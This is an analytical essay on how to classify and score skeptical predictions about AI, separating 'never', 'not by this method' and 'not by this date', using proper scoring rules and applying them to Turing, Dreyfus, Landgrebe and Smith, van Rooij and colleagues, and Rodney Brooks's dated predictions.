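# Separating "never" from "not soon" in skeptical predictions about AI

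## What AI skeptics predict and how a prediction is scored

People who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some ability often state the doubt as a flat prediction, which tends to leave unclear how much they are claiming. Suppose a skeptic wrote in January 2020, "AI won't be doing original science." This could be an *impossibility claim*, meaning that AI will never do original science by any method. It could be a *route claim*, meaning that a named method won't produce this ability, though another might. For example, the skeptic may have been thinking of language models, which are programs that learn to write by predicting text. Or it could be a *timing claim*, meaning that AI won't do original science before a stated date, such as the start of 2030.

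These can come apart. Someone who expects machines to do original science in the 2050s, by a method nobody has invented yet, accepts the route claim and the timing claim and rejects the impossibility claim. It doesn't work the other way round. If no machine ever does original science, then no language model does, and no machine does before 2030, so whoever accepts the impossibility claim is committed to all of it. That makes it the boldest reading, and the one that the widest range of later events would make false:

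| What happens | Impossibility claim: "no machine, ever" | Route claim: "not with language models" | Timing claim: "not before 2030" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model does original science in 2026 | False | False | False |
| Some other kind of system does it in 2026 | False | Open | False |
| A language model does it in 2035 | False | False | True |
| Some other kind of system does it in 2035 | False | Open | True |
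| No machine has done it by the end of 2035 | Open | Open | True |

The "open" entries for the route claim may seem harsh. If another kind of system reaches the goal, skeptics of language models will feel vindicated, but a language model could still reach it later. That event would settle whether language models got there first, so a skeptic who wants credit for it should have predicted that they would not.

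Earlier work classified AI predictions differently. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) sorted a database of 257 predictions, going back to the 1950s, into four classes: dated timelines, "if A, then B" scenarios, plans that would succeed if someone carried them out, and a mixed class of "issues and metastatements". The mixed class included impossibility results and the physicist David Deutsch's view that nobody can build an AI without a fundamental new understanding of epistemology. Deutsch's view is closer to a route claim, since it allows that AI could be built once someone develops that understanding. Only 95 of the 257 counted as timeline predictions, which can be checked once their dates pass.

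### What waiting can confirm

A timing claim such as "not before 2030" can be scored as right or wrong by January 1, 2030, and nothing that happens later changes the result. An impossibility claim has no date on which it can be scored as right. One success would make it false, but a century without success wouldn't prove it, because success could come in year 101. The same is true of a route claim with no date.

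The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this asymmetry. He read natural laws as prohibitions, so that the conservation of energy amounts to "There is no perpetual motion machine." As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, experience can never verify such a universal statement, but a single genuine counterexample falsifies it. The prediction "No machine will ever do original science" has the same form.

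The opposite claim, that some machine will someday do original science, is an existential statement, so the asymmetry is reversed. One success proves it, and no amount of waiting refutes it. An optimist who gives no date, like a skeptic who gives none, therefore can't be proved wrong by the passage of time alone. If they give a date, either can be shown wrong by the time it arrives, because there is only a finite period to check.

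Failed attempts can still make an impossibility claim more believable. Popper called a theory that has withstood rigorous testing "corroborated," which he distinguished from "proven."

### Events and resolution criteria

People can score a prediction only if they agree on an *event* that either happens or doesn't. "Original science" is too vague to be one. *Resolution criteria* are the conditions, fixed in advance, under which the event counts as having happened. Popper saw a similar problem in refuting universal claims. One counter-instance is logically enough, but researchers have to decide whether to accept an apparent counter-instance, and he compared that decision to a jury's verdict under known rules.

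The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a good test of how widely such rules apply. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, found the proof while working with Claude, the company's language model. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

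Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask of such a proof. Does the theorem as written in Lean mean the same as the conjecture that mathematicians know? Does Lean accept the code without errors? Is the theorem that the code proves really the one announced? And does the proof work only because of a bug in Lean's core? The Lean and Mathlib communities answered them within about a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had matched the theorem to the standard statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Because Buzzard posted the questions before the release, nobody could have changed them to suit the result.

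That settles whether the proof is correct, but whether the skeptic of 2020 was wrong depends on criteria missing from the invented sentence, such as whether mathematics counts as science and whether a result counts if an expert guided the work. Torres cites Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, who contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. If the criterion is a new mathematical or scientific result that experts accept as correct, with human help allowed, the Riemann proof meets it. Because the method was a language model and the year was 2026, the skeptic's sentence is then false on every reading. If the criterion rules out expert guidance, the Riemann proof doesn't qualify and the single-prompt results are the ones to examine. If only laboratory science counts, neither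 the proof nor those results qualify.

Most old predictions didn't include scoring criteria, so a scorer has to supply them afterwards. Armstrong and Sotala recommend looking for the most reasonable version of a prediction that can be tested by observation, and they warn against overstating an argument one dislikes or understating one's own. One of their examples is Bruce Edmonds's argument that there is no universal intelligence, meaning one that performs better than average in every circumstance. This argument permits an algorithm that outperforms every human in every situation a human would ever encounter, so it excludes almost nothing as a prediction about what machines will do, even though it at first seems to rule out AI.

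### Horizons and censored cases

A *horizon* is the date up to which someone scores a forecast. The *cumulative probability* at a given date is the chance that the event happens on or before that date. Our skeptic might have said 2% by the end of 2024, 10% by the end of 2029 and 40% by the end of 2059. These figures can't fall as the date gets later, because anything that has happened by 2029 has also happened by 2059. If they level off below 100% no matter how late the date, the difference between that level and 100% is the *probability of never*. A skeptic who is certain of an impossibility claim gives 0% at every date.

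Predictions often have to be scored before the event has happened. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, give the example of a forecast, covering the next 168 hours, of when a river will first rise above the major-flood level. If that doesn't happen within the week, the scorer knows only that the wait is longer than 168 hours. This is a *censored case*, in which the event has not happened by the time of scoring, so nobody knows when it will happen or whether it will happen at all.

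Setting such cases aside and scoring only the events that did happen can favor forecasters who expect events too early. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that fail at random times and invented several forecasters to predict the failures. One of them, Hannah, states the correct probabilities given what she knows. Another, Penny, has the same information but expects failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed, and when only those products were scored, Penny scored better than Hannah. Likewise, scoring only the abilities that machines have already reached will tend to favor people who predict early dates for AI, whether or not they know more.

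### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no forecast at a single horizon, the best-known penalty goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from "hedging", by which he meant forecasting something other than what they thought would happen because the scoring system paid better for it. For one event, the *Brier score* is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

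Brier score = (*q* − *x*)²

Here *q* is the announced probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose the skeptic gave a 10% chance that AI would do original science by the end of 2029. If it does, the penalty is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If it doesn't, the penalty is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. (Brier's original formula also adds the squared gap for the "no" outcome, which doubles both numbers and leaves every ranking as it was.)

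A single case can't show that 10% was the wrong forecast, even if the event happens and the penalty is as high as 0.81. Judging the forecast takes a series of similar cases. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten events and one happens, the average penalty is 0.09. Forecasting 0% every time would average 0.10, and forecasting 50% every time would average 0.25.

A *proper scoring rule* is one under which forecasters expect their best score by stating what they believe. If any other statement would give them a worse expected score, then Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper, and the Brier score passes that stricter test. A little algebra shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster believes and *q* the one the forecaster announces. The expected penalty is

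*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't change *p*(1 − *p*). The other term reaches its minimum of zero when the announced probability equals the forecaster's belief. Our skeptic, who believes 10%, has an expected penalty of 0.09 for announcing 10% and 0.10 for announcing either 0% or 20%.

Penalizing the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, is improper, though it seems just as reasonable. With a belief of 10% and a forecast of *q*, the expected penalty is 0.1 + 0.8*q*, which is 0.18 for the honest forecast and only 0.10 for a forecast of 0%. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) gives the general result that the best forecast under this rule is 0 when the belief is below one half and 1 when it is above. A skeptic who thought "probably not by 2030" would do best to say "certainly not by 2030". That is a flaw in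 any scoring rule, and especially here, where the whole difficulty is telling degrees of doubt apart.

Counting right and wrong predictions, as a columnist might when reviewing old ones, has a milder form of the same defect. Gneiting and Raftery classify this method as proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster can't expect to score better by exaggerating, but can score just as well: if the event doesn't happen, a skeptic who thought it 45% likely and one who thought it 0% likely both get full marks.

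Strictly proper rules also differ in how heavily they penalize misplaced certainty. If the event happens, a forecast of 0% gets a Brier penalty of 1, only 0.19 worse than a forecast of 10%. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Its penalty is about 2.3 for the 10% forecast and infinite for the 0% forecast. The choice of rule makes little practical difference for most weather forecasts, but it matters for a skeptic who says "never" and means 0%. A single AI success would give that skeptic a bad Brier score on one forecast, but an infinite total logarithmic penalty, however good their other forecasts were.

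### Planning for ten years

Suppose that in January 2020 the director of a research institute has to decide whether to redesign its training for the coming decade to prepare for machines that do original science. The redesign would cost $1 million. If such machines arrive within the ten years, the institute loses $10 million if it hasn't prepared and nothing further if it has. Preparing is worth the money when the chance of arrival within ten years is above 10%.

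Suppose a director is deciding whether to spend money preparing for machines that could do original science within ten years, and asks two skeptics. Ruth thinks there is a 70% chance that machines will never do original science, but she puts the other 30% within the decade because she thinks that if the present approach works, it will work soon. Karim is sure that machines will do it eventually, but gives a 5% chance for the next ten years. Ruth is much more doubtful that it will ever happen, yet the director should prepare if her odds are right and save the money if Karim's are. A survey that recorded both as "doubtful" would omit the ten-year probability, which is the one number the director needs. The probability of "never" matters more to someone whose plans have no end date, such as a funder deciding whether to back an open-ended search.

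The choice of horizon can also change which forecaster scores better. Taggart and colleagues computed a separate Brier score for each possible date in their simulation, treating each date as the one that matters to some user. One forecaster, Omar, knows a good deal about each product but expects failures later than they happen, while another, Muli, knows less but has no such bias. Omar scored better at horizons up to about six and a half months, so a user who had to decide by month four would have done better to rely on him despite his bias. Muli scored better beyond seven months.

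## The view that machines cannot do it in principle

Before AI had a name, people were already listing things that machines would never do. Turing (1950) collected some of them in the paper that proposed what became the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Skeptics claimed that a machine would never be kind, have a sense of humor, tell right from wrong, make mistakes, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience, use words properly or do something really new.

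People usually gave no support for these claims, and Turing thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly, did one narrow job and were useless for a slightly different one, so people assumed that all machines must be like this. He compared this reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Turing attributed many of the machines' limits to their small storage. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare.

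Turing also answered some of the claims individually. He said that a machine could make mistakes on purpose if its perfect arithmetic would expose it to a questioner. He answered the complaint that a machine can never surprise us by saying that machines often surprised him.

Turing's diagnosis counts against a "never" given without a reason, but not against an argument that names an obstacle that would stop any machine, including kinds nobody has seen yet. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several such obstacles. Some say that human skill can't be written down as rules, others that mathematics can't model a system like the brain, and others that learning to behave like a person would take an astronomical amount of computation.

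### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when most AI researchers were working on symbolic AI, meaning programs that apply explicit logical rules to symbols. As Landgrebe and Smith summarize his argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a symbolic program has a skill only if someone can state that skill as rules. But human thought doesn't follow a logical pattern, and people can put only the end product of a tiny fraction of their mental activity into logical form. The rules will therefore leave out most of what a skilled person does, and Dreyfus concluded that symbolic AI was bound to fail.

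Turing had already considered a similar argument, that people aren't machines because no set of rules could tell them what to do in every situation. For example, a driver might have rules to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but no rule for when a fault makes both appear together. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behavior, which are laws of nature applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People could lack complete rules of conduct and still obey complete laws of behavior, so he denied that the argument shows they aren't machines.

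Failing to find such laws also would not show that there are none. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one.

Turing also suggested building a skilled machine without writing the skill down, by programming something simple, like a child's mind, and teaching it. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside. Engineers now make language models in roughly this way. They write the training procedure, and the model learns the skill from examples.

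Dreyfus's argument is most convincing as a claim about one route to AI, hand-written rules. Even there it has a gap, because a machine can sometimes match a human skill by a different method. Dreyfus disparaged chess programs in 1965, and two years later he lost to one called Mac Hack. It searched through possible moves and didn't rely on its programmers having written down a chess master's intuition.

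### Systems that mathematics cannot model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith agree with Dreyfus about symbolic AI but make a much broader claim. They argue that nobody will ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least equals human intelligence or copes about as well with the world people live in. They mean this to cover any type of software that anyone might invent, so it is an impossibility claim in the full sense. Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, called theirs perhaps the strongest argument ever made against AGI. It runs as follows:

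1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people are.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system takes a mathematical model that can predict the system's behavior.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

"Complex" is a technical term here. The parts of a complex system depend on one another, energy flows through it, its behavior varies with context, and the range of states it can be in keeps changing. Simon (2023), another reviewer, identified the claim about modeling such systems as the one on which the argument depends.

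Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, state the core of their formal argument in terms of *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who keeps going will get about as many bad rounds as good ones. Each pair of one good and one bad round multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round, so nearly everyone eventually goes broke.

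Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has the same kind of problem. Developers train a model until it makes few errors on a sample of data, and they can expect few errors on later cases if those cases come from the same fixed distribution. Human behavior and its surroundings keep changing, so a model's good record on past data does not guarantee that it will perform well in the future.

That is true, but a machine may still succeed without a guarantee that it will. Some non-ergodic processes are also easy to model. One line of arithmetic completely describes Peters's gamble, though Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the example doesn't generalize to real complex systems. They still need the claim that no model of a complex system could ever be good enough.

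One objection from physics is that the brain is a physical system, and David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can obtain. This is a good reply to anyone who plans to copy a brain particle by particle. However, it makes the obstacle sound practical, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves write of the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models.

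Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argued that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows only that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. Their answer in the book is that getting around the obstacle would take a discovery even more far-reaching than the calculus, and that nothing of the kind is in sight. That is a reason to expect a long wait, but it doesn't prove that nobody will ever make the discovery.

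A reader could accept all the mathematics and still reject steps 2 and 3. People hold conversations without a mathematical model that predicts what the other person will say. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, so at least one physical system does this without anyone having modeled the process first. They consider and reject ways of reaching AGI without emulating human intelligence, but their conclusion depends on having ruled out every such way.

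### Learning that would take too long

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant much more to the optimists. They assume that human thought is a form of computation and that some program could reproduce human behavior. Their claim is that finding this program by learning from examples is *intractable*, meaning that the time and data needed grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount would be enough.

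In the thought experiment, an engineer named Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can freely draw error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The program must fit within a fixed amount of memory, but a suitable program that fits is guaranteed to exist.

The standard for success is also very low. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviors, and let *B*ₛ be the ones a human might show in situation *s*. The program *A* has to satisfy

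Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is what random choice would achieve. If people might show 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviors in a situation, random choice is right 1% of the time, and the program has to beat 1% by the margin ε(*n*), where *n* is the length of the situation's description. The margin can shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. The learning method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its probability of success doesn't shrink faster than this.

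The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets sample inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and must determine whether a small, efficient program predicts every answer or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. An earlier result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that the puzzle is intractable.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it several times on the puzzle's samples, test the resulting programs on fresh samples and keep the best one. If that program beats chance, a perfect program exists, and if it doesn't, almost certainly none does. The solver could then solve an intractable puzzle quickly, which is a contradiction, so Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast method.

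Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that arguments of this type depend on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.

The more serious problem is that the theorem may not be about human behavior at all. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues describe a method that learns from examples of what people do, while their proof requires a method that works on *any* source whose examples a computer can generate efficiently. Human behavior is much more structured than such a source has to be. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could exploit this structure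 to learn human behavior and still be useless on Perfect-vs-Chance.

Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "human-like behavior" with "recognizing the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labeled photographs. Every step still follows, but a neural network learned to do this in 2012. The same reasoning would also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

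This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. A type of problem can be intractable in general even though many problems of that type are easy, so van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behavior is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy thinks that would require a precise mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behavior is feasible to learn.

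Turing had found a similar gap in arguments from Gödel's theorem, which implies that any given machine of a certain kind will fail on some questions. He accepted the theorem but noted that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits.

Even if the proof worked, it wouldn't support an unqualified "never". Van Rooij and colleagues call human-like AI possible in principle, and their forecast is about systems made "within the next few decades or so". They combine a claim about every way of learning from examples with a claim about timing.

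### Performance and understanding

Turing's list mixes abilities that an observer can check, such as using words properly, with experiences, such as enjoying strawberries and cream. He suspected that many complaints about abilities were really about consciousness. He expected people to be unimpressed if he described how a machine might do one of these things, because they thought any mechanical method "rather base".

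In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Writing a good sonnet would meet only part of this demand, because no sonnet, however good, could show that the machine felt anything. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that another person thinks, and that we rely on a "polite convention" that everyone does.

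John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, completely separates "never" from "not soon". Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. Outsiders pass in questions and get back answers as good as a native speaker's, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Critics have replied that the whole room might understand even if the person doesn't. Searle assumes perfect performance from the start, so a machine that performed well wouldn't refute his argument, however soon it was built.

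Mortimer Taube's remark about chess shows how easily scorers can miss this distinction. Taube, who had a doctorate in philosophy and invented an influential system for indexing documents, wrote in 1960 that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football." He was writing about what playing a game involves. A human player sees that a line on the board is empty, while a digital machine has to calculate this, and he thought much of the enjoyment of chess came from such spatial relationships. People have quoted his remark as one of the worst predictions ever made about computers, but he wasn't denying that a machine could choose good moves, so IBM's Deep Blue didn't refute him by beating the world champion in 1997.

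Another argument against Taube concerns the word "play". Someone blind from birth can play chess without ever seeing an empty line, and it would be odd to say that they aren't really playing. This argument would have been just as good in 1960. Any credit Taube might get also depends on what "play" means. If no machine victory can refute his claim because it was never about winning, then it also didn't predict how well machines would play.

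Some skeptics make both kinds of claim in the same paper. As Guerzhoy recounts in his 2026 paper, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They also argued that neither GPT-2, a language model of the time, nor any other pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, released the same year, could do such sums, so a scorer should record the arithmetic prediction as failed. The claim about meaning is still in philosophical dispute and should be left unscored.

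### The case against scoring by date

Landgrebe and Smith describe their claim as "modal and universal", meaning that it is about what any machine could ever do. They review evidence that popular AI benchmarks overstate what models can do, but say it would be a mistake to treat this as support for their thesis, since a bad test of an ability doesn't show that the ability is absent.

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which shows why they would object to a deadline. The reason to believe a physicist who rules out perpetual motion is the conservation of energy, and a critic should explain what is wrong with that law. Nobody asks the physicist for a date or counts each year without such a machine as a successful prediction. Landgrebe and Smith can likewise ask their critics which premise is false. If all the premises are true and the conclusion follows, it doesn't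 matter how many other people have wrongly said "never".

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view, and said that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment. No machine had passed his test by then, so he was too optimistic about the timing.

People who hold this view are right that a deadline is the wrong test of an impossibility claim. But the case against perpetual motion machines rests on conservation of energy, which a vast range of unrelated experiments supports, and none of the proposed obstacles to AI has comparable support. While people still disagree about whether an obstacle is real, what machines do is evidence. If the obstacle would prevent machines from doing a task and a machine then does it, at least one premise of the argument for impossibility is false.

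Elon Musk said in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. The University at Buffalo's publicity for the book, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), answered that this wouldn't happen, "not by 2025, not ever!" The prediction about 2025 was right, since the year ended without AI that surpassed people in general. But many people who expect AGI would have agreed with that prediction, so it does little to support "not ever".

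### Which predictions can be checked

Dreyfus's argument implies that programs made of hand-written rules won't acquire the full range of human skills. As of late 2026, this prediction looks correct, since the leading systems are language models that learn from data. It isn't settled, because someone could still succeed with rules. The argument implies nothing about how far trained systems will get.

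Van Rooij and colleagues also write that real AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, which is to do slightly better than chance at picking something a person might do. This is hard to believe for written conversation. Almost every random string of letters is gibberish, so the chance level is close to zero, and a language model's reply is usually something a person could have written.

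They could answer that the theorem is about what happens as situations get more complex, and that such successes come from simple ones. But they don't say how complex a situation has to be before learning breaks down, so it is unclear what success would count against their claim. They also write that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. That may often be true, but unless someone fixes the test in advance, any pass can be attributed to uncritical testing.

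The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't bear directly on whether AI is human-like, since hardly any humans could produce such a proof. It poses more of a problem for their claim that the impossibility theorem also rules out human-level reasoning and problem-solving, although an expert guided the work.

Landgrebe and Smith make the most specific prediction. They expect that machines won't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (a token is a short piece of text) on tests that developers keep out of training and constantly renew.

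The skeptics' own evidence counts against this view, because it includes models solving problems on code that was kept out of their training. Top systems had scored near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting those scores in February 2026, after it audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. SWE-bench Pro used private code to make that less likely, and leading models scored about 23% on it at its release in 2025. Its tasks were also harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much the models had relied on solutions they had seen.

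The paper's prediction is false as written. The paper is dated October 9, 2026, and a month later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude can't have found that proof in its training material, because nobody had one. An expert guided that work, but expert guidance doesn't explain the single-prompt results that OpenAI released in October.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a closed world of fixed rules, and that they meant open-ended situations that keep changing. This would fit their book, in which they called the success of DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go a stunning achievement that applied only to a narrow set of problems. But this prediction would be narrower than the one they made, and they would have to name a test and a passing mark before anyone could score it. They also made a bolder claim that might be easier to check, that nobody will ever engineer a machine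 with general cognitive performance "even at the level of vertebrates such as crows". Researchers could test this by giving a robot the same unfamiliar puzzles that they give crows.

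## The view that it will not come soon, or not by present methods

The roboticist Rodney Brooks also thinks that machines are a long way from matching animals. He predicts that before 2048 no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. But unlike Landgrebe and Smith, he has no doubt that intelligent machines are possible. In a 1990 paper, which Buteau quotes in a collection of lessons from Brooks's career, he called human beings an "existence proof of the possibility of intelligent entities".

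Brooks mostly disputes the dates, while other skeptics who think the goal is possible, such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, mostly dispute the method.

### Brooks's labels

Brooks began studying AI as a graduate student in 1976, later ran MIT's AI laboratory and founded several robot companies. On January 1, 2018, he published *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), a list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. In the same post, he observed that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it works.

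Each prediction has one or more of three labels. "NET 2028" means "no earlier than 2028", so the prediction is wrong only if the event happens before 2028. It is still right if the event happens in 2060 or never. "BY 2027" means that the event will happen by the end of 2027. A few predictions have both of these labels, and they are wrong if the event happens before the first date or has not happened by the second.

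The third label is NIML, for "not in my lifetime". Brooks defines it as "not before 2050", so it is a claim about timing, even though it sounds close to "never". He applied it to a robot with any real idea of its own existence, or with a six-year-old's understanding of other people. His prediction would still be correct if someone built such a robot in 2051.

### Why the dates are late

In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, explained why he expects new technology to take so long. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid laboratory demonstrations. Software then typically takes another twenty years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. A technology must be in large-scale use for over fifty years before it reshapes the economy. Hype moves much faster than any of these, and he thinks people mistake its speed for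 the technology's.

Self-driving cars are one of his examples. In 1987 he saw a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich, and in 2012 he rode in a predecessor of today's Waymo taxis. By August 2026 Waymo was licensed to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny fraction of the cars there.

A reader suggested that these cycles might be getting shorter, especially with generative AI. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that people had made it in all of his examples. His reply is a reason to doubt the idea but doesn't refute it, because he chose the examples, and his own scorecard includes a case of rapid growth that he "certainly did not foresee". SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when he made his predictions, and 582 times eight years later. He had made no prediction about Falcon 9's launch rate, so the scorecard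 didn't count this as an error.

### Two hits

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well and that overall he had been a little too optimistic. In July 2026, he shortened the list in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* by grading seven predictions before their dates had arrived. He marked six "no earlier than" dates as correct and one "by" date, 2026 for more than weekly suborbital tourist flights, as too optimistic. By his count, that left 19 predictions open, five of them "not in my lifetime".

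One of the six was that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Some people took offense at this in 2018 because they thought it was too pessimistic. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%, and it reached only 10.5% in its record quarter, when buyers were rushing to use an expiring tax credit. The prediction is unusually easy to grade because it specifies a published number, a threshold and a date. It is weaker evidence that he understands how fast technology moves, because electric car sales depend so much on policy. In Norway, where taxes favor electric cars, they made up 89% of sales in 2024.

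Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025 and planned to double that in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He originally meant taxis that needed no human help, but in July he agreed to count services in which remote staff sometimes step in, which made his prediction less likely to come true.

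His record looks good compared with the industry's promises. He has tracked twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those has come true, even late.

### Misses and a doubtful hit

Brooks, a well-known skeptic, expected that by 2025 companies would deploy a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't easily fall into recognizable patterns. He graded his own prediction as too optimistic. He thought language models had met the second requirement but had no proper memory of past events. ChatGPT could by then save details from earlier conversations, so a more lenient grader might have called the prediction a partial success.

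He may have made the opposite error about taxis. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let people choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He didn't count it as a miss, because people were helping the cars remotely. But he later accepted remote help for the fifty-city prediction. By that standard, the taxi prediction would probably be a miss. His best defense is that Waymo still doesn't always go where the passenger asks. In August 2026 one of its cars left him somewhere other than his house, after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

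Brooks's most relevant prediction for language models was that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. (Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers.) He also said that someone was already working on it and had already published papers about it. He considers the prediction correct, because language models became the next big thing in 2023 and the key paper behind them dates from 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the year.

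This seems too generous. Language models are deep learning, and Brooks himself describes them as built on the same kind of network with many more layers. If "beyond deep learning" means a different technique, then language models, the big event of 2023, don't satisfy the prediction, and it fails unless something else arrives by the end of 2027. If it only means the next wave of excitement, he was right, but he predicted little about where the technology was going.

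In January 2024 Brooks also wrote that another AI winter, meaning a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner", as the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported. Two years later he wrote that AI and robotics were at the peak of popular hype, so the winter hadn't come. But this is a worse forecast than anything on his 2018 list, because he said "may" and gave no date, so a scorer can't mark it wrong.

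### How good the method is

Brooks deserves a lot of credit for this exercise. Few people on either side of the debate have published dozens of dated predictions, kept the original wording and graded them every year. He also explains his grades, and without those explanations readers couldn't see most of the mistakes in his grading.

However, the labels don't show how confident he was, which is the usual drawback of counting right and wrong predictions. If none of ten events labeled "NET 2028" happens before 2028, all ten labels are correct, whether he gave each event a 1% or a 45% chance of happening sooner. If he had stated those probabilities, his average Brier penalty would be 0.0001 in the first case and about 0.20 in the second.

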